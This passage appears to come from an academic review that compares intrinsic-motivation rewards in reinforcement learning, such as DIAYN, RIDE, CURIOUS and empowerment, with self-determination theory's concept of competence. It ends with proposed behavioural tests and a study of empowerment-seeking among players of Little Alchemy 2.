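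*Advancing Self-Determination Theory via Computational Modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the analysis, no longer lists skill use, the facet that fits DIAYN. It names only effectance, task performance and capacity growth. Skill use still has some basis in self-determination theory, whose 2017 definition of competence mentions the "exercise" of one's capacities. But anyone using the shorter list has to ask whether DIAYN rewards effects, performance or growth.

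### Effects and skills in use

Lintunen and colleagues' example of effectance is RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward an agent for changing its surroundings:

$$r = \frac{\lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

Here φ is a learned description of the state that leaves out whatever the agent can't influence, and N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state. A change of size 2 in φ gives a reward of 2 on the first visit to the new state, 1 on the fourth and 0.2 on the hundredth.

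RIDE's reward is closer to White's idea than DIAYN's is. RIDE gives no reward to an agent that causes no change, whereas a DIAYN skill can earn the full reward by holding an unusual pose. RIDE's reward also shrinks with each visit to a state, unlike DIAYN's. This fits White's view that effectance subsides once a situation offers no new possibilities, and Deci and Ryan's later point, made in 1985, that people soon get bored when they merely exercise the same skill.

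RIDE also differs from White's account in other ways. Its count restarts every episode, so opening the same door earns the full reward again in the next episode. *RIDE* presents this lasting reward as an advantage, because the agent still has a reason to explore late in training. RIDE also scores one action at a time and has no skills, so it rewards the agent for having effects but not for being able to choose among them.

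Variational intrinsic control fits the idea of noticing an opportunity because it can learn which skills give the most control from a given starting state. This applies only when the agent learns its distribution over skills, which Gregor and colleagues kept fixed in their first experiment. This notion of opportunity is also limited, because if five skills lead reliably to five different places, the agent learns to use them equally often, and the reward gives it no basis for choosing one over the others on a particular occasion.

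DIAYN fits the idea of noticing that a skill is in use almost by definition, because its discriminator is trained to identify the current skill. But the discriminator and the policy are separate networks. The policy receives the skill code as an input, so it can run the right skill without detecting which one is in use. The discriminator's output affects the policy only through the reward used to update the policy's weights.

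Lintunen and colleagues make another point that seems to describe DIAYN better. They observe that an agent must be able to tell its skills apart before it can be motivated by using, performing or improving one of them, and that self-determination theory leaves this precondition unstated. Mutual-information training produces skills that meet the precondition, but an agent can have such skills and still lack competence motivation.

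Deterding and colleagues cite DIAYN and some learning-progress methods as signs that a single mechanism might produce both competence-seeking and novelty-seeking behaviour. DIAYN is weak evidence for this, because its reward tends to be low in unfamiliar states.

### Improvement and difficulty

DIAYN rewards an agent for how recognisable its skills are, not for how much they improve. The reward does rise as the skills become easier to recognise, but any reward rises as an agent gets better at earning it. A reward for improvement has to fall back to zero when the improvement stops.

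Deterding and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model of a person practising a task. Let s(t) be the degree of success on attempt t, from 0 to 1. If competence means performance, the person's satisfaction is s(t). If it means growth, satisfaction is s(t) − s(t−1), the gain since the previous attempt. They assume that gains shrink with practice.

The table shows their model applied to three tasks, with DIAYN's reward for comparison. The last column assumes that the agent has 50 skills, that a success identifies the skill with certainty, and that a failure reveals nothing about which skill was running.

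| Success on the first attempt | Satisfaction from performance | Satisfaction from growth, on the second attempt | DIAYN's average reward, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.91 |

An agent that could choose its task by DIAYN's reward would pick the one it can already do. A person who cared only about performance would do the same, while one who cared about growth would pick the hardest. If the agent failed at each task in a distinct, recognisable way, all three tasks would earn 3.91 nats, so difficulty would not affect its choice. The agent has no reason to prefer a moderate challenge in either case.

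Seeking growth isn't the same as preferring moderate challenge either. In this model, a person who seeks growth chooses the hardest task she can learn, then leaves it as her gains shrink. By the sixteenth attempt, the hard task yields a gain of only 0.018, so a new task of medium difficulty, which yields 0.05, becomes more attractive.

Self-determination theory isn't consistent about how much challenge people prefer. Deci and Ryan wrote in 1985 that intrinsically motivated people prefer achievement tasks on which they have less than an even chance of success. In 2017 they described the best challenges as ones that people can master most of the time. Recent studies find that people report feeling more competent as tasks get easier, yet people choose very hard games and keep playing them. Deterding and colleagues suggest that the competence questionnaires mostly measure performance. Of the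 three general questionnaires they examine, only one has an item about growth: "I have been able to learn interesting new skills recently."

### Learning progress

Some agents do respond to their own improvement. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, train an agent that uses learning progress to decide what to practise. In their experiments it controls a robotic arm and manipulates cubes. The designers divide the possible goals into groups, called modules, each concerned with one part of what the agent observes. For each module, the agent keeps a list of results from recent test trials, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of these results is its estimated competence, and learning progress, LP, is the rate at which that average changes. The agent chooses module i out of N with probability

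$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where ε sets how often it ignores progress and chooses at random. Suppose that an agent has four modules and that ε is 0.2:

| Module | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Chance that the agent practises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Pushing | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Lifting | 70% | 60% | 32% |
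| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The agent makes no progress on reaching, which is too easy to improve, or on stacking, which is still too hard. It therefore tends to practise tasks of intermediate difficulty, even though no rule favours them. Because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, the agent also practises lifting, at which it is getting worse. *CURIOUS* reports that agents in the cube experiments moved on to more complex goals as they learned and went back to goals they were forgetting.

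Learning progress determines which goals the agent practises and which stored experiences it learns from. A separate reward for reaching the goal trains its movements. A familiar limitation is that a person defined the modules. If none of them covers stacking, the agent will never practise it, however quickly it could learn.

People seem to respond to progress too, but not only to progress. Deterding and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ten and co-authors in which people freely chose among tasks in an online game. The model that best fitted their choices combined performance, growth and a preference for reducing uncertainty.

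An agent can also add new skills instead of strengthening the ones it has, but this is harder to reward. In a 2004 system by Barto, Singh and Chentanez, the agent adds a skill whenever it observes a new salient event, such as a light coming on or a bell ringing. It earns more reward for reaching the event when its model did not predict that it would, and the reward fades as the prediction improves. Lintunen and colleagues note two limitations. The designers chose the salient events in advance, and the agent adds skills automatically, without being rewarded for it.

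They also treat variational intrinsic control as rewarding a larger repertoire, because the term −log p(z|s_0) is highest on average when the agent uses all its skills equally. But with a fixed number of codes, this rewards using the whole repertoire, and the incentive ends once the agent regularly uses every code. In 2024, three of the same researchers proposed a method that comes closer to rewarding growth, in which the agent chooses skills by how much it expects practising them to diversify the whole set.

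### The rewards side by side

Here, "hard" means difficult to learn, not far away or rarely visited.

| Method | What it rewards | Does the reward stop growing? | Does the agent seek hard outcomes? | Does it prefer states with many options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational intrinsic control | Skills that an observer can identify from where they start and end | Yes, with a fixed set of skills | No | No |
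| DIAYN | Skills that an observer can identify from each state, plus random actions | The recognition reward does, with a fixed set of skills | No | No |
| DADS | Predictable changes that other skills would not make | Yes, with a fixed set of skills | No, and clumsy attempts lose reward | No |
| METRA | Distance travelled in a skill's own direction | Only when the skill goes as far as space and time allow | Only if they are also far away | No |
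| Option-preserving agent | Potential empowerment of the current state | Yes, in the best state it can reach | Only if they lead to more control | Yes |
| RIDE | Size of the change an action causes, reduced by repetition | It shrinks with repeated visits in an episode | No | Partly, since it draws agents to places where they can change things |
| CURIOUS | Learning progress, for choosing what to practise | It falls to zero when improvement stops | Yes, while the agent is improving at them | No |

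An option-preserving agent that waits in the best-connected cell of a grid has many outcomes available but is not rewarded for getting better at reaching them. CURIOUS follows learning progress and so improves its skills, but it is not rewarded for keeping options available and could improve in a room it can never leave. Belikov notes that a designer can train one policy both to use the control available in a state and to visit states where more is available. This training would still not reward improvement for its own sake.

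### Whether the motive belongs to the agent or its training

The comparison so far is between rewards, which are part of training. Once a DIAYN agent is trained, an engineer can delete the discriminator and every skill will run as before. The policy does not compute how recognisable the skill is, and training did not require it to represent that. The reward explains how the policy came to behave as it does, much as natural selection explains why some moths look like tree bark without the moths having to want to be hard to see. On this view, any competence motivation belongs to the training process and not to the trained agent.

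Deci and Ryan's test for a psychological need supports the objection. People do badly when conditions thwart their need for competence, but a skill that has finished training performs equally well whether its discriminator is accurate, broken or removed.

In *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, Baldassarre (2019) says that motivations select behaviour, set how much energy goes into it, and generate signals for learning. DIAYN's reward performs only the third function, because the agent draws its skill at random. He also observes that hunger goes away and comes back, while curiosity about a particular thing tends to disappear for good once the animal has learned it. DIAYN's reward doesn't disappear after learning, since a perfected skill keeps earning the maximum. The pressure to change does disappear, because training alters a policy only when some other behaviour would earn more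 reward.

The objection depends on what counts as the agent. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, adopt a model in which the critic, which computes the intrinsic reward, is inside the agent. If the agent includes the policy, the critic and the learning algorithm, then deleting the discriminator removes part of the agent. People have no comparable stage at which their habits are frozen and whatever formed them is removed. A violinist may also play a practised fingering without any wish to improve, but that wish shows in what she decides to practise next.

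This reply works best for agents whose estimates of control or progress continue to guide what they do. One way to check is to remove the estimate and see whether behaviour changes immediately:

- A finished DIAYN skill behaves as before.
- Variational intrinsic control, if it is still learning its distribution over skills, can no longer shift towards the skills that give more control.
- CURIOUS loses its basis for choosing what to practise and has to choose at random.
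- Mohamed and Rezende's agents lose their guide to the next step, because they act by comparing the estimated empowerment of the states they could move to.

Two agents can behave alike and still differ on this check. Ji and her co-authors used estimates of potential empowerment as a reward to train an agent that picks up a key and then goes to the middle of a room. Once trained, it can follow that route without estimating anything. An agent that chose each step by comparing estimates might take the same route, but it would be using a measure of control when it acted.

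An estimate can pass the check without measuring competence. Baldassarre classes empowerment separately from novelty and curiosity because empowerment measures properties of the environment or of the agent's actions, not what the agent has learned. An agent that chooses states by empowerment therefore has a standing preference for control, which is only part of what White meant by competence motivation. CURIOUS has a standing preference for improving, but only at goals its designers listed.

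The reward formula is also not enough to tell what a particular network has learned. A large policy might learn to represent how much control it has if that helped it earn reward. Finding out would require looking inside the network or testing its behaviour in situations that training did not cover.

### Behavioural tests

One useful test would be to take away some of an agent's control after training. Suppose an agent can normally open several doors with a key, and an experimenter moves the key to an unfamiliar place. No task requires opening the doors. An agent with only trained habits should keep making its usual movements, including useless attempts to open the doors. An agent that still estimates how much control it has should look for the key, if its model of the world can predict what the key would do. This kind of loss must never have occurred in training, because otherwise fetching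 the key could itself be a habit.

Another test would let the agent choose which of three tasks to practise. It always succeeds at the first, its success rate on the second is rising from 30% to 40%, and the third is impossible. An agent that chooses by recognisable success should keep doing the first task, while one motivated by improvement should practise the second until its progress slows and then move on. The impossible task would identify agents that prefer failure or unpredictable results.

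Some published results come close to these tests. CURIOUS favours practising a skill that is improving over one it has mastered, which is the choice the second test is designed to detect. But its formula guarantees this choice, so the result shows that the mechanism works and doesn't reveal a motive that nobody built in. The agent that walled off the lava kept control it already had, and Ji's agent gained control by picking up a key, but neither had to recover control after losing it unexpectedly.

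The main experiments on DIAYN, DADS and METRA measured how far the skills spread and how useful they were for later tasks. An agent could do well on both measures with only trained habits. Lintunen and colleagues cite several comparisons of agents with different intrinsic rewards but say that more research is needed on how such agents behave. Deterding and colleagues suggest using simulations to find the conditions under which the predictions of rival models of competence differ most, and then testing people under those conditions. This approach would also suit artificial agents.

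### Empowerment in human play

The best evidence that people seek something like empowerment comes from an online game. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make others. The game contains 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) produce anything. Players receive no reward beyond the elements themselves. They made 4,691,033 attempts, an average of 158 each, and ended with an average of 51 elements.

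Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. For example, clay and life make a human, which can help make 83 others, while space and life make an alien, which can help make one. This number doesn't depend on whether the player uses the element, so it is closer to potential than to effective empowerment.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it was more empowering. The regression coefficient was 0.47 for people and 0.04 for simulated players who chose at random. People were also more likely to keep playing if they had just made empowering elements (a coefficient of 0.41), but less likely if their recent attempts had simply succeeded (−0.31). Brändle and colleagues suggest that players like to stop after a success that leads to nothing further.

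Here, people kept playing when a success opened up further possibilities. A reward based on potential empowerment has a term for that, but DIAYN's reward does not. A reward for reliably producing an outcome might be a reasonable model of people's motive if success alone kept them playing.

Besides empowerment, players' choices reflected how likely a combination was to work, how uncertain they were about an element and how recently they had made it. When Brändle and colleagues removed the elements' meaningful names in a separate experiment, the effect of empowerment vanished. They conclude that people use their knowledge of the world to judge which elements will be useful. This result doesn't show that the motive itself had gone, because a player who can't guess what a meaningless symbol will combine with can't pursue empowerment. The result also fits another explanation, that people may prefer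 "human" to "alien" partly because they find humans more interesting, since removing the names removes that attraction too.

*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, a follow-up by Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, suggests that age matters. It compared adults with children, who in earlier research had sought out uncertainty more than adults do, and, as its title indicates, found that the two groups explore differently. This limits how widely the earlier finding applies but doesn't contradict it for adults. If children rely less on empowerment, one reason could be that they know less about what combines with what.

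Seeking empowerment in this game overlaps with capacity growth, because each useful element extends what a player can make. But the game requires little practice. A player who makes the "human" element has more options but isn't any better at combining elements, so the study provides little evidence about the wish to master something difficult.

### Function and feeling

Self-determination theory defines competence as a feeling of being effective, and its questionnaires ask people about conscious experience. Deterding and colleagues consider the objection that a formula for objective progress could therefore fail to capture competence in this sense. They reply that if the feeling evolved to guide people towards greater competence, it should roughly track their actual competence.

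That argument is about what feelings probably track in a species that already has them. It gives no reason to think that anything that tracks competence also has feelings. In CURIOUS, learning progress is the difference between two averages, and it directs practice whether or not any experience accompanies it.

Belikov describes bumblebees that roll small balls without any reward and calls their behaviour intrinsically motivated. In that functional sense, an agent that practises where it is improving can be intrinsically motivated too. This leaves open whether a bee feels anything when it rolls a ball and whether a robot arm wants to stack cubes. Counting how often the arm chooses to practise would not show whether it wants to.
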